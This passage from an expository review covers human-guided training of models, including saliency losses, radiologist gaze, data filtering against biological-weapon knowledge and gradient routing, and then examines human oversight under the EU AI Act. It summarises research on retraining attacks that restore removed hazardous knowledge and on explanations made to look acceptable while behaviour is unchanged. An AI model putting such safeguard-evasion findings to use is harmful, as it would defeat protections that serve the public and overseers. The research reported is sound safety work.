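The studies also used different tests. In Dembinsky and colleagues' shifted test, a known shortcut no longer worked. Most of the attack types in the iris test had appeared in training, and nobody had identified a shortcut in the images. CYBORG may therefore have helped differently, by directing the network to useful texture that it could not find from 765 labelled images alone. The network trained on 20,000 clothing images needed less of this help, which would fit the lack of improvement when there was no shortcut.

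Finally, CYBORG's loss used the CAM, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues trained only with input gradients. The class score comes from the cells of the CAM, so changing the CAM changes which parts of the last layer supply the score. An input gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to an image, so a network can become less sensitive to small changes in the coloured square and still respond to whether the square is red or blue. CYBORG's loss may therefore affect behaviour more directly, although each cell of a CAM draws on a wide area of the image and can carry information from outside the region it appears to mark. Dembinsky and colleagues' results do not show how well a CAM loss would have worked on the clothing.

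These differences make the two results compatible. Altering the inputs looks better when the marks are exact and the shortcut lies outside them, while a penalty looks safer when people may have left something useful unmarked.

### When the explanation is also the target

Boyd and colleagues averaged each network's CAMs over all the test images. In every task, the guided networks' maps looked more like the human maps and varied less between training runs. The researchers conclude that the guided networks focus on the regions people consider important. But they made these maps in the same way as the maps in the loss, which had pushed every training run towards the same human examples. The result shows that the pattern carries over to new images, but it is much weaker evidence that the networks' decisions depend on those regions.

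Dembinsky and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. For example, their invariance loss penalises the share of the map outside the clothing, and importance mass is the share inside, so the two shares add up to 1. A high importance mass after this training mainly shows that the training lowered the loss.

Some invented numbers show how guidance can weaken the evidence a map provides. Suppose that without guidance, 90% of the pneumonia models that rely on the lungs have maps centred on the lungs, compared with 20% of those that rely on the token. Such a map multiplies the odds that a model relies on the lungs by 4.5. Now suppose that training on maps raises the two figures to 98% and 80%. The same map then multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. A map centred on the token remains informative. It multiplies the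 odds that a model relies on the token by 8 without guidance and by 10 with it. A radiologist can therefore still use a guided model's map to find a fault, but a map that looks right is only weak evidence that the model relies on the lungs. Other studies have shown that a developer can make a model's explanations look acceptable while its behaviour stays the same.

Whether guidance changed what a model relies on is best checked with a different kind of explanation from the one used in the loss. For example, a network trained on input gradients could be tested with occlusion. The guided clothing networks showed large gains with gradients but only weak gains with occlusion, LIME and SHAP, and the weak gains are better evidence of what the networks relied on.

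Tests of behaviour don't use explanation maps, but they can still measure what the network was trained to do. The sufficiency objective trains a network on images showing only the clothing, and accuracy on such images is one half of the foreground preference. With this objective, lower accuracy on images showing only the shortcut is stronger evidence, because the network never had to learn to ignore those images. With the uncertainty objective, higher accuracy on clothing-only images is stronger evidence, because the network was trained to be unsure when it cannot see the clothing.

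None of the four objectives directly targets accuracy on a shifted test, so it allows the fairest comparison between them, provided the developer has not already used the test to choose λ. Isolating or breaking a shortcut requires knowing what it is. When nobody knows, the best available test is data from a new source, like the X-rays from Indiana that exposed the pneumonia model, though this would not reveal a shortcut common to both sources.

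## Does guidance still help with large pretrained models?

Most of the gains described so far come from small image classifiers that learned their task from one or two thousand annotated examples. With so few examples, many solutions fit the labels, so a hint about which parts of an image matter can make a large difference. A large model has usually learned from millions of images or billions of words before training on the task, and it may already have picked up what the hint would supply.

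The earlier results are mixed. Edited sentences lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on outside text but not that of BERT, which had less pretraining. On iris images, however, few of the foundation models that Dowling and colleagues tried beat even an unguided DenseNet on average. More direct evidence comes from studies that add human judgement to language models and to vision-language models, which take both images and text as input.

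### Gaze in a vision-language model

Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, trained GazeX, a vision-language model with 2 billion weights, on radiologists' gaze. GazeX starts from Qwen2-VL, a general-purpose model. The gaze data are 3,032 recordings of five radiologists dictating their findings on chest X-rays while an eye tracker followed their eyes. The researchers trained on 2,442 recordings and kept the other 590 for testing.

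Whenever a radiologist mentioned a finding, a program collected the fixations from the previous 2.5 seconds, grouped them into clusters and drew a box around the densest part of each. It also made a short video showing the clusters on the X-ray in the order the radiologist had viewed them. The radiologists' only input was where they looked and what they reported. GazeX learned from this material to predict the clusters and boxes that belong to a finding, follow the radiologists' viewing sequence, and put shuffled video frames back in order. Because gaze is a training target, the finished model can read an X-ray without it.

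On the test recordings, the centres of GazeX's predicted clusters had a correlation of 0.63 with the radiologists', both horizontally and vertically. Qwen2-VL reached only 0.44 and 0.37, although Lee and colleagues had fine-tuned it on the same kind of boxes. This is a gain in plausibility, which GazeX was trained for.

Removing the three tasks one at a time gave better evidence that gaze improved the model's diagnoses. Each removal lowered precision, recall and F1 for the findings in the generated reports, and the largest drops came from removing the two tasks that use the order of viewing. But those tasks also trained the model further on X-rays and the radiologists' dictated findings, so some of the benefit may come from that extra training.

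Comparisons with other systems don't settle this either. GazeX answered 65.1% of a set of questions about chest X-rays correctly, the best result among models with up to 32 billion weights. But several of the other models had not been trained on that question set, and an answer counted as correct only if one of its phrases exactly matched a reference phrase. Lee and colleagues have not yet measured whether GazeX helps radiologists miss fewer findings.

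### Human descriptions in the prompt

In *Generalist Multimodal LLMs Gain Biometric Expertise via Human Salience*, Piland, Dowling and colleagues (2026) from the University of Notre Dame tried to give large models human guidance without training them. They asked 8 experts and 70 non-experts to judge iris images aloud and explain what they noticed. They then transcribed these explanations and added examples to the prompts of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.2-Vision. This is not human-guided training, because the models' weights stayed the same, and the models need the explanations every time they judge an image.

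The test had 224 images, 30 of them real, healthy eyes and the rest divided among seven attack types. A short prompt asked whether the eye was real and healthy. A long one also told the model to act as an expert examiner and listed things to check, such as texture and reflections. The table shows the share of attacks each system accepted, averaged over the seven types, and the share of real eyes it rejected. The last column is the researchers' own score, where lower is better.

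| System | Attacks accepted | Real eyes rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, short prompt | 65% | 0% | 0.416 |
| Gemini, short prompt and descriptions | 40% | 3% | 0.183 |
| Gemini, long prompt | 22% | 17% | 0.062 |
| Gemini, long prompt and descriptions | 18% | 30% | 0.053 |
| Llama, short prompt | 68% | 17% | 0.422 |
| Llama, short prompt and descriptions | 45% | 23% | 0.190 |
| Llama, long prompt | 65% | 5% | 0.411 |
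| Llama, long prompt and descriptions | 13% | 64% | 0.074 |
| DenseNet trained with human maps | 55% | 0% | 0.345 |
| Human examiners | 18% | 44% | 0.062 |

The descriptions improved the score in all four comparisons, and Piland and colleagues conclude that the descriptions let Gemini outperform people. But the score favours models that tend to call eyes fake, because it averages eight squared error rates, seven for attacks and only one for real eyes. A model that calls every eye fake has an error rate of 0 for each attack and 1 for real eyes, so it scores 0.125, far better than DenseNet's 0.345. Llama called every eye fake in two other versions of the experiment, where the prompt included longer descriptions that Gemini had helped write.

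The result is different if we take a plain average of the two error rates in the table. With the short prompt, the descriptions cut this average from 32.4% to 21.5% for Gemini and from 42.4% to 34.2% for Llama. With the long prompt, they raised it from 19.4% to 24.0% for Gemini and from 35.0% to 38.5% for Llama. Gemini's increase is small, since its rejections of real eyes rose only from 5 to 9 out of 30. The descriptions clearly helped only when the prompt contained few other instructions.

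The comparison with DenseNet, trained with CYBORG's loss, is also uneven. DenseNet was tested on each attack type after training without it, while the prompts described an example of every type. The study still shows that a large pretrained model can be useful for analyzing irises without iris training, so it is less safe to assume that annotating images is worthwhile.

### Choosing what a language model reads

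A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. This too is supervised training, usually with a cross-entropy loss, but the correct answers come from the text itself, so nobody has to label examples by hand. People can again guide training through the inputs, the model's internal workings or the loss. In the studies below, their guidance mostly concerns what a model should not learn or imitate, which makes it looser than a radiologist's map that shows how to solve the task.

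The simplest intervention is to remove text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this as a safeguard for models whose weights anyone can download. Users can retrain such models, and earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps of further training.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for documents with at least two of these terms. One version, the "strong filter", removed every match, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In the other version, a second model reviewed the matches in the final stage and kept nearly half, so the filter removed only 4.96% of that stage's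 documents. This second model was trained on biology texts labelled by experts and general texts labelled by a language model.

People therefore chose the subject and supplied some of the examples, while programs determined what happened to each document. Nobody could have read every document, because the models trained on 550 billion tokens. The reviewing model used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

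The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering. They tested the models on questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Some of these questions had a shortcut, since always choosing the longest of the four answers gave 46% accuracy. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate test, where the models scored each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had little effect on scores for general knowledge and reasoning.

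The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on relevant text, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report more than ten times the resistance of the best earlier safeguards. This is still a modest barrier to a determined attacker, because each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. The researchers suggest that finding good training text may be harder than running the training, though they did not test how much text an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

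Filtering cannot stop a model from using information that someone supplies later. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity on harmful text, largely prevented this. But none of the models withstood an attack that combined retraining with a supplied passage.

Filtering did no visible harm to general ability, but standard benchmarks would probably miss damage to a narrow field, and the strong filter discarded many documents that the reviewing model considered harmless. The researchers also had a language model rewrite the biology documents with errors and added these versions to the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over removing the documents, and it often increased the models' scores on the questions they were supposed to fail.

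### Confining what a model learns to one place

Filtering depends on finding the unwanted text. If a filter misses some of it, the model learns from what remains, and the knowledge can end up anywhere in the network. Gradient routing tries to collect such knowledge in a part of the network that a developer can later delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which internal values can pass on a training signal:

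$$\tilde{a} = m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

Here *a* is an internal value and *m* is usually 0 or 1. The function "stop" leaves the value unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant, so the model's output is the same whatever *m* is. When *m* is 1, the example can change the weights that produced *a*, and when *m* is 0, it can't change them through *a*. A developer sets *m* for each kind of example to control which parts of the model learn from it.

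Cloud and colleagues trained a small language model with 28 million weights on children's stories. They wanted to remove what it learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. They added extra neurons to some layers, directed learning from selected words in those stories mainly to the new neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. A short round of training on the other stories then repaired some of the damage. The extra neurons temporarily changed the architecture, although routing learning to chosen parts of a model doesn't require this.

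When the researchers labelled every forest story, filtering gave the most lasting result. When they labelled only some of them, routing worked better than filtering, even after they retrained the model on 64 forest stories. However, routing worsened the model's performance on the stories it was supposed to keep, and performance fell further as they routed more text.

The likely reason is an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the chosen part of the network has learned something useful from the labelled examples, it also helps with similar unlabelled ones, so training does less to teach the rest of the network the same thing. In a larger model, they routed only the word "California" to a single internal value, but words such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento" also became closely associated with that value.

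They also tried the method on a model with 700 million weights, routing 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to one region. They deleted the region, repaired the model with ordinary text and then retrained it on two biology documents. Its loss was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion on biology text and 0.032 higher on ordinary text. This means the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 17% on biology text and 3% on ordinary text, on a geometric average. The difference remained when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the deletion had affected more than the model's predictions of those words.

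This test is much weaker than the one O'Brien and colleagues used, because retraining on two documents for 20 steps is little evidence of what would happen after 10,000 steps. The experiment also shows how little a person has to specify. The researchers chose 20 words, a region of the network and the strength of the routing, and training determined what else went to that region. But the results were sensitive to these choices, and absorption may not make up for a poor choice of words.

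Partial labels can also help when the aim is to choose between behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained a program to move around a grid with two kinds of target, one wanted and one unwanted. The training signal showed which kind it had reached only in some episodes. They routed learning about the two kinds to separate modules, then used only the module for the wanted kind. With 5% of the targets labelled, this worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as many labels. A program trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid the unwanted target when the training signal reflected its choice and to approach it otherwise. However, the grid is far simpler than any practical task, and the method works only if the program still behaves sensibly without the module for the unwanted kind.

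### Switching off concepts during fine-tuning

A developer who starts from a finished model can't control where it learned things during pretraining, but can use concept ablation fine-tuning, which switches off chosen directions in the model's internal activity while it learns a new task. A direction is a pattern across many internal values that may correspond to a concept. In the original method (Casademunt and colleagues, 2025), people pick the directions. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) describes that method as a way to suppress unintended generalisations such as gender bias, and applies a similar idea to hospital notes.

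The task was to predict from a discharge note whether a patient would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Only about 1,830 of the 49,832 notes were for patients who died in that period. The layout and standard phrases of a note can vary with local habits, so a model might use them as a shortcut.

To find such features, Mu and Chen trained a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, in this case 64 out of 8,192 for each token. For each feature, a language model read the ten passages that activated it most and described what they had in common. It did this three times, and the researchers suppressed the feature only if every reading classified it as a formatting or anonymisation artefact with no relation to mortality. The suppression subtracts the feature's contribution from the model's internal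 activity:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j$$

Here *h* is the list of internal values for a token, *S* is the set of suppressed features, $z_j$ is how strongly feature *j* is active, and $d_j$ is its direction. The rest of *h* stays the same, including anything the autoencoder did not capture. The later layers then learn the task without the suppressed features.

The method, called CAST, raised the AUC in five of the eight main comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning. The largest gain was from 0.832 to 0.858, and the three losses were all below 0.004. For the model with the largest gain, deleting the visible artefacts from the notes gave an AUC of 0.855, so most of the benefit was possible without access to the model's internal activity. But deleting the artefacts lowered the AUC in the other three settings.

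As a control, Mu and Chen also tested wrong guidance in one model, suppressing as many mortality-related features as they had artefacts. This made predictions worse, whereas suppressing the artefacts improved them, so the improvement did not come from suppressing features in general. Suppressing random features would be a more demanding control, because removing evidence about mortality was almost certain to do harm.

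All the notes came from one hospital, so the study did not test the method's main purpose, which was to help the model cope with another hospital's templates. People provided little of the guidance. They decided that formatting should not matter and set the rule for unanimous readings, but a language model judged the individual features. Mu and Chen recommend that clinicians check its choices, since an apparent artefact may carry clinical information. This would return the decision to people, and reviewing a list of features would be far easier than annotating tens of thousands of notes.

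### Filtering and altered losses on the same data

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared several of these routes directly. Developers at the time mostly added human preferences after pretraining, and the experiment tested whether it was better to include them from the start. The researchers trained each 124-million-weight model on 3.32 billion tokens to avoid one of three things: offensive text, personal information, or Python code that breaks the language's style guide.

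A program scored every sentence or line of the training data. For offensive text, the scorer was a classifier that had learned from a collection of labelled comments. For code, it was a standard style checker. People therefore made the rules or labelled examples, and the program applied their judgement to the whole dataset. The researchers used the scores in several ways:

- **Filtering** removes documents with poor average scores.
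- **Conditional training** keeps everything but puts a marker for "good" or "bad" before each sentence or line. In use, the prompt starts with the "good" marker.
- **Unlikelihood** reverses the aim of the loss for bad text, with a penalty of $-\alpha\log(1-p)$, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the token that actually follows.
- **Reward weighting** multiplies the usual loss by $e^{R/\beta}$, where *R* is the score, so that better text has more influence. A variant uses the difference between the score and the model's own prediction of it.

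With α set to 1, a model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the next token of an offensive sentence incurs an unlikelihood penalty of 2.3. Lowering that probability to 0.1 reduces the penalty to about 0.11. Ordinary cross-entropy would instead reward the model for copying the sentence.

Conditional training gave the best overall balance between avoiding unwanted text and keeping general ability. It reduced the average offensiveness score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering produced code with fewer style violations, but balanced this less well with general ability. The researchers estimated general ability from how closely a model's predictions matched those of the much larger GPT-3, an indirect measure that favours models trained in the usual way.

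Conditional training, the most successful method in Korbak and colleagues' comparison, guides the model through its inputs. They present it as one of several training objectives, but it only adds markers to the text, and the loss is still ordinary next-token prediction. It let the model learn from offensive text without imitating it in use. Pretraining with the markers reduced offensive output much more than adding them in a later round of training did.

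Later work on larger models supports part of this argument. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies from 2025 in which models trained on data without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate, even after safety training, than models that had seen such text. Researchers in both studies suggested that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as virology, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Their paper does not test this explanation directly, and the studies also differ in model size, filters and attacks.

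## Does guiding training count as human oversight?

Coglianese and Crum recommend human-guided training for legal as well as technical reasons. Their 2024 argument has four steps:

1. Regulation of AI is becoming management-based. It requires firms to identify and manage risks by a documented process, without prescribing the technique.
2. Such regulation calls for human oversight of high-risk systems, during development as well as in use.
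3. Training forms a model's behaviour, and is arguably the only time when people can influence what the model learns on its own.
4. High-risk uses should therefore rely more on human-guided training than on data-only training.

Coglianese and Crum add that well-documented guidance could speed up regulatory approval. Much of this depends on what "oversight" means in law and in practice.

### Regulating the process

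Coglianese's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, compares management-based regulation with two alternatives. A prescriptive rule tells firms how to build a product, and a performance rule sets a result the product must achieve. For a pneumonia model, a prescriptive rule might make developers blur everything outside the lungs in the training X-rays, while a performance rule might require an AUC of 0.9 at a hospital that supplied no training data. A management-based rule would make the developer work out how the model could fail, take steps to prevent those failures, test whether the steps worked and keep records.

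Coglianese prefers management-based rules for AI because the technology and its uses vary too much for a regulator to prescribe one design, and because goals such as fairness are hard to turn into a test. Regulators already use such rules for food safety and chemical plant security, where facilities differ widely.

Coglianese and Crum develop the idea with a metaphor in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). A guardrail keeps cars on a fixed road and needs no attention once installed, whereas a leash lets a dog explore but protects other people only while someone holds it. They cite studies linking management-based rules to lower toxic air pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses. They also warn that firms may produce the required plans just for show unless regulators or outside auditors check them.

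Guided training fits into such a process. A developer might recognise that the metal token reveals the hospital, have radiologists mark the lungs, train the model with these marks, test it at a new hospital and change the method if the model fails. But the developer could follow the same process with data-only training, for instance by collecting X-rays from twenty hospitals. Training is important enough to manage carefully, but that does not necessarily mean developers should use human guidance.

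Coglianese and Crum are more cautious on this point in the 2025 article than in the 2024 one. They write that regulation would have firms consider guided training and explain whether and how to use it, rather than dictate its use. They find it most promising where a system affects safety or rights, where human expertise offers distinctive insights, where outputs must agree with experts, or where training examples are scarce. They also acknowledge that guidance is costly and does not always work, and that it is unclear how many annotations are enough.

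Coglianese and Crum base their suggestion about faster approval on a comparison with medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration has a fast track for drugs that treat serious conditions and show early advantages over existing treatments. They concede that the comparison is inexact, but think that documented guidance might justify waivers or exemptions. The difference is important because evidence of a drug's advantages shows what it does for patients, whereas a record of guidance shows only what the developer did. On synthetic faces, a blob drawn by one formula worked better than thousands of human drawings, though the drawings would have made a much more impressive record. Regulators who relaxed their scrutiny in return for such records would reward the effort whether or not it made the model safer.

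### What the rules require

Coglianese and Crum wrote their first article before the European Union adopted its AI Act. They quoted a late-2023 draft of Article 14, which allowed human oversight to consist of measures "identified and built, when technically feasible, into the high-risk AI system". They read this as an invitation to build oversight into the model itself, and predicted that training high-risk models without human oversight would no longer be permitted.

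The final text keeps the phrase, but the rest of the article gives it a different purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers (the companies that develop the systems) must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". A provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

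- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system safely, for instance with a stop button.

A stop button is a built-in measure that clearly serves these purposes. Adding a radiologist's map to the loss function does not help anyone monitor, override or stop the model. It might help people interpret the output, if guidance makes the model's saliency maps easier to understand. But this training can also make the saliency maps look right when the model relies on something else, which would encourage the over-reliance that Article 14 warns about.

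A concept bottleneck fits Article 14 better, because a doctor can correct a concept score before using the answer. Leakage limits how far the doctor can trust the score, but being able to correct it still helps with oversight. Some forms of guidance can therefore support oversight under Article 14, although the article does not require any of them. A provider could comply with a data-only model if people can oversee it effectively in use.

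Article 14 also describes oversight as a protection against risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. One of those requirements, Article 10 on training data, covers most forms of guidance more directly. *Article 10* requires providers to have suitable practices for design choices, data collection, annotation, labelling and the formulation of assumptions, among other things. Marking image regions is a form of annotation, and the belief that a model should look where a radiologist looks is an assumption. According to *Recital 67*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction and reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, data sets, including their labels, should be relevant and sufficiently representative. These rules govern the quality of any guidance a provider uses, but they don't require a provider to use it.

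Annex IV of the Act sets out what the technical documentation must contain. The European Commission's *Annex 4* page lists the system's architecture, training methods, data origins and labelling procedures, with a separate item for the oversight measures needed under Article 14. The copy published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, specifies that these include technical measures to help deployers interpret the output. The Act therefore separates the description of how a provider trained a model from the assessment of how people will oversee it.

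None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I. Annex I concerns products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, so the later date would probably apply to software that reads X-rays. The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit particular requirements for some of these products where existing laws protect people equally well.

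The American part of the argument is now much weaker. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, called for careful oversight of AI and for risk management, especially in federal agencies. It never directly imposed binding requirements on AI firms, and President Trump has since rescinded it (Coglianese and Crum, 2025).

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 on how organisations manage AI, is a form of self-regulation. An organisation that follows it must define a process for assessing how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, and must document, review and "continually improve" its management system. None of the requirements that Coglianese and Crum quote from the standard favours guided training over data-only training. Like the AI Act, the standard supports their claim that regulation is becoming management-based, but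 not their conclusion about how to train a model.

### Monitoring and intervention

The law might use too narrow an idea of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law to define human oversight more broadly, as a deliberate activity intended to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The people assigned to it monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when necessary. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

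Most human-guided training does not meet this definition. The 363 online workers who marked faces for CYBORG never saw the predictions of the model trained on their marks, so they could not monitor it, and they had no authority to correct or stop it. The same is true of a radiologist whose eye movements are used in a training set. These people's knowledge influences the model, but they do not oversee it. If anyone oversees the model during training, it is the developer who decides how much weight the maps get and checks the result.

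Teso and Kersting's explanatory interactive learning comes closer to human oversight, because a person sees each prediction with its explanation and corrects what is wrong. The person both monitors and intervenes, but does so while the model is still learning, whereas Gaube and colleagues' definition concerns the risks of a system in use.

Gaube and colleagues' definition does include retraining, however. They distinguish three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a developer might track a model's performance over many patients and retrain the model when its results get worse. In compliance oversight, a hospital's compliance officer might order the retraining on the basis of patient reports.

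Guided training can therefore be part of oversight when it responds to a problem that monitoring has revealed. Suppose a hospital discovers that its pneumonia model reacts to the markings of a new scanner, and the developer retrains the model with maps that exclude those markings. The maps are then part of an intervention, whereas they would only have been a precaution in the original training.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses "intervention" more narrowly, to mean changing what a system does for a limited time or in a particular case, after which the system returns to normal. For example, a driver might pause automatic parking while a group of children walks past. Herrmann classes the original training as configuration and any later training as reconfiguration, so guided training is never an intervention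 in this sense. Correcting one patient's concept scores in a bottleneck model is an intervention because it affects only that case.

Herrmann also explains how the corrections people make while using a system can guide the training of its next version. Some truck drivers switch off their brake assistant near motorway entrances, where merging cars can trigger unwanted braking, and then forget to switch it on again. A button that pauses the assistant briefly would solve the immediate problem. If drivers press it at every motorway entrance, the developer should change the system permanently. The system can record such interventions, and a developer can use them as examples for retraining.

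The two frameworks classify retraining differently, but both require someone to notice a problem while the system is in use and be able to act on it. A single round of guidance before release provides neither. *Leashes, not guardrails*, by Coglianese and Crum, compares an AI tool whose objective does not match its firm's goals to a badly trained dog. The same distinction applies in this metaphor, because good training makes a dog safer to walk but does not replace the person holding the leash.

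### Before and after release

Guidance still has an important advantage over oversight in use, because it can prevent harm before the system makes its first decision. Overseers often fail to prevent harm. In 2018, a self-driving test car in Arizona struck and killed a woman crossing a street at night. As Coglianese and Crum recount, the car's AI detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not tell what she was or whether their paths would cross. The person responsible for taking over was allegedly watching television on her phone.

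People are generally bad at staying alert through long periods of only watching, so this was not just one person's lapse. Gaube and colleagues warn that appointing an overseer in such cases can create an illusion of control.

Even an attentive overseer can miss a shortcut. A radiologist who checks a pneumonia model's answers one at a time may never notice that the model relies on which hospital the patient came from, because many of those answers are correct. Effective guidance during training would discourage the shortcut in every future case.

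The argument is most persuasive for systems that act without human review. Coglianese and Crum write that human attention must focus on training in these systems, because nobody checks the individual decisions. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of several interacting models or agents, which may need safeguards set up before deployment.

But besides guiding an autonomous system's training, people also choose its data, labels, loss function and conditions of use. After release, they can monitor its results over days or weeks and withdraw it if necessary. Under Article 14, oversight measures must match the system's level of autonomy, so greater autonomy does not remove the need for them. For remote biometric identification, the article also requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some law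 enforcement and border control. The provider could not replace those two people with guidance during training, however well the model was guided.

Guidance also cannot respond to anything that happens after training ends. Suppose a model has learned from radiologists' maps to ignore the metal tokens used at two hospitals, and a third hospital installs a scanner that leaves a faint pattern across the lungs. The maps do not exclude this pattern, because it did not exist when the radiologists made them, and it lies inside the region that the maps mark for the model to use. Someone has to notice the resulting errors, override the model or stop using it, and have it retrained.

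Guidance could make later oversight less effective if the model learns to miss the same things as the people who check it. If a model and a radiologist each miss 10% of tumours and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only 1% of tumours. If guidance has taught the model to overlook exactly what the radiologist overlooks, they will both miss 10%, and the radiologist will catch none of the tumours the model missed. The real overlap would probably fall between these extremes. A developer could measure it by comparing the tumours that reviewers miss with those missed by guided and unguided models.

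Guidance is better described as a way to reduce the risks that overseers will face than as a replacement for overseers. A provider that counted guidance as oversight could claim to have met the requirement before anyone had watched the system work.

### Who answers for an error?

Oversight also establishes who is responsible when something goes wrong. Guidance complicates this because, as Coglianese and Crum point out, it spreads the burden of error between people and the model. If a radiologist's mistake leads a guided model to make similar ones, it may be hard to tell whether a particular error came from the radiologist or the model.

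A developer can investigate the cause of a model's errors by retraining it with different guidance. Suppose a guided model misses 12 of 40 small tumours behind the heart, an area that the annotators rarely marked on their maps. The developer retrains it several times without the maps and several times with maps corrected by experts. If both versions miss about four tumours, the original maps probably caused most of the additional misses. If both still miss about 12, the images, the labels or the network are more likely to be the cause. This method works for a pattern of errors, but it can rarely connect one patient's missed tumour to one annotator's drawing, because training combines thousands of examples and its results vary from run to run.

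Knowing what caused an error does not settle who should answer for it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and that organisations may then use them as scapegoats. Annotators are especially vulnerable to this because they usually do not know how heavily their marks will count, what other evidence the model will use or where a hospital will install it. They may owe their employer careful work, but they can't prevent the release of an unsafe model.

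The provider should answer for the errors of the finished model, including those that began with an annotator, because it selects the annotators, decides which annotations to discard, sets the weight of the guidance, tests the model and puts it on the market. The deployer should answer for how it uses the model and for ignoring signs of failure. This roughly follows the division of tasks in Article 14, under which the provider identifies the oversight measures and the deployer may have to carry out some of them. The article contains no rule about who compensates a patient.

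Responsibilities can still become unclear if several people share them. Gaube and colleagues tried out a form for documenting oversight, using AI in hiring as an example, and this showed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The same could happen between the radiologists who guide a model and those who later check its answers.

### What an auditor would need to see

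An auditor cannot judge any of this without records. *TechOps* (2025), which offers documentation templates for the AI Act, explains that structured documentation supports audits and regulatory oversight. But most of the items on training in Annex IV describe what the provider did. An auditor who wants to know whether guidance had an effect also needs comparisons, so a useful file would contain at least the following:

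| Record | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| The original human maps or highlights, the annotators' qualifications and instructions, and the reasons for discarding annotations | Whether the guidance contains the expertise that the provider claims |
| The training method, every setting tried, and the data used to choose between them | Whether the guided model had more tuning than the model it is compared with |
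| Models trained on the same data with labels only and with shuffled or random guidance, over several runs | Whether the content of the guidance made a difference |
| Results on data from a new source that played no part in earlier choices | Whether the model still works when familiar shortcuts may fail |
| A log of failures, overrides and retraining after release | Whether anyone responds to new problems |

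The comparison with wrong guidance is the easiest to leave out and one of the most informative. Without it, an auditor of HINT and SCR, the two methods for answering questions about pictures, would have credited human judgement with a gain that random cues also produced. An auditor should also discount any kind of saliency map that the loss was designed to improve.

These comparisons require extra training runs, which are inexpensive for a classifier that learns from 2,000 X-rays. A developer that guides the pretraining of a large language model may be unable to afford a second full run, but could instead compare smaller models trained in the same way. The auditor would then have to judge whether the result carries over to the larger model.

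Oversight of a system in use is harder to audit than guidance during training. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards yet for judging whether oversight is effective, or whether overseers understand a system's limits and recognise their own tendency to over-rely on it. Regulators may be tempted to accept records of guidance as evidence of oversight, because they are much easier to inspect than a person's alertness.

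Gaube and colleagues' form would make this substitution easier to spot. Whoever fills it in must state, for each layer of oversight, who is responsible, what information they receive, how often they look at it and what they have the authority to do. For a guided pneumonia model, a provider and a hospital would have to name the person who tracks its errors and the person who can take it out of use. Naming the radiologists who drew the training maps would not meet either requirement.
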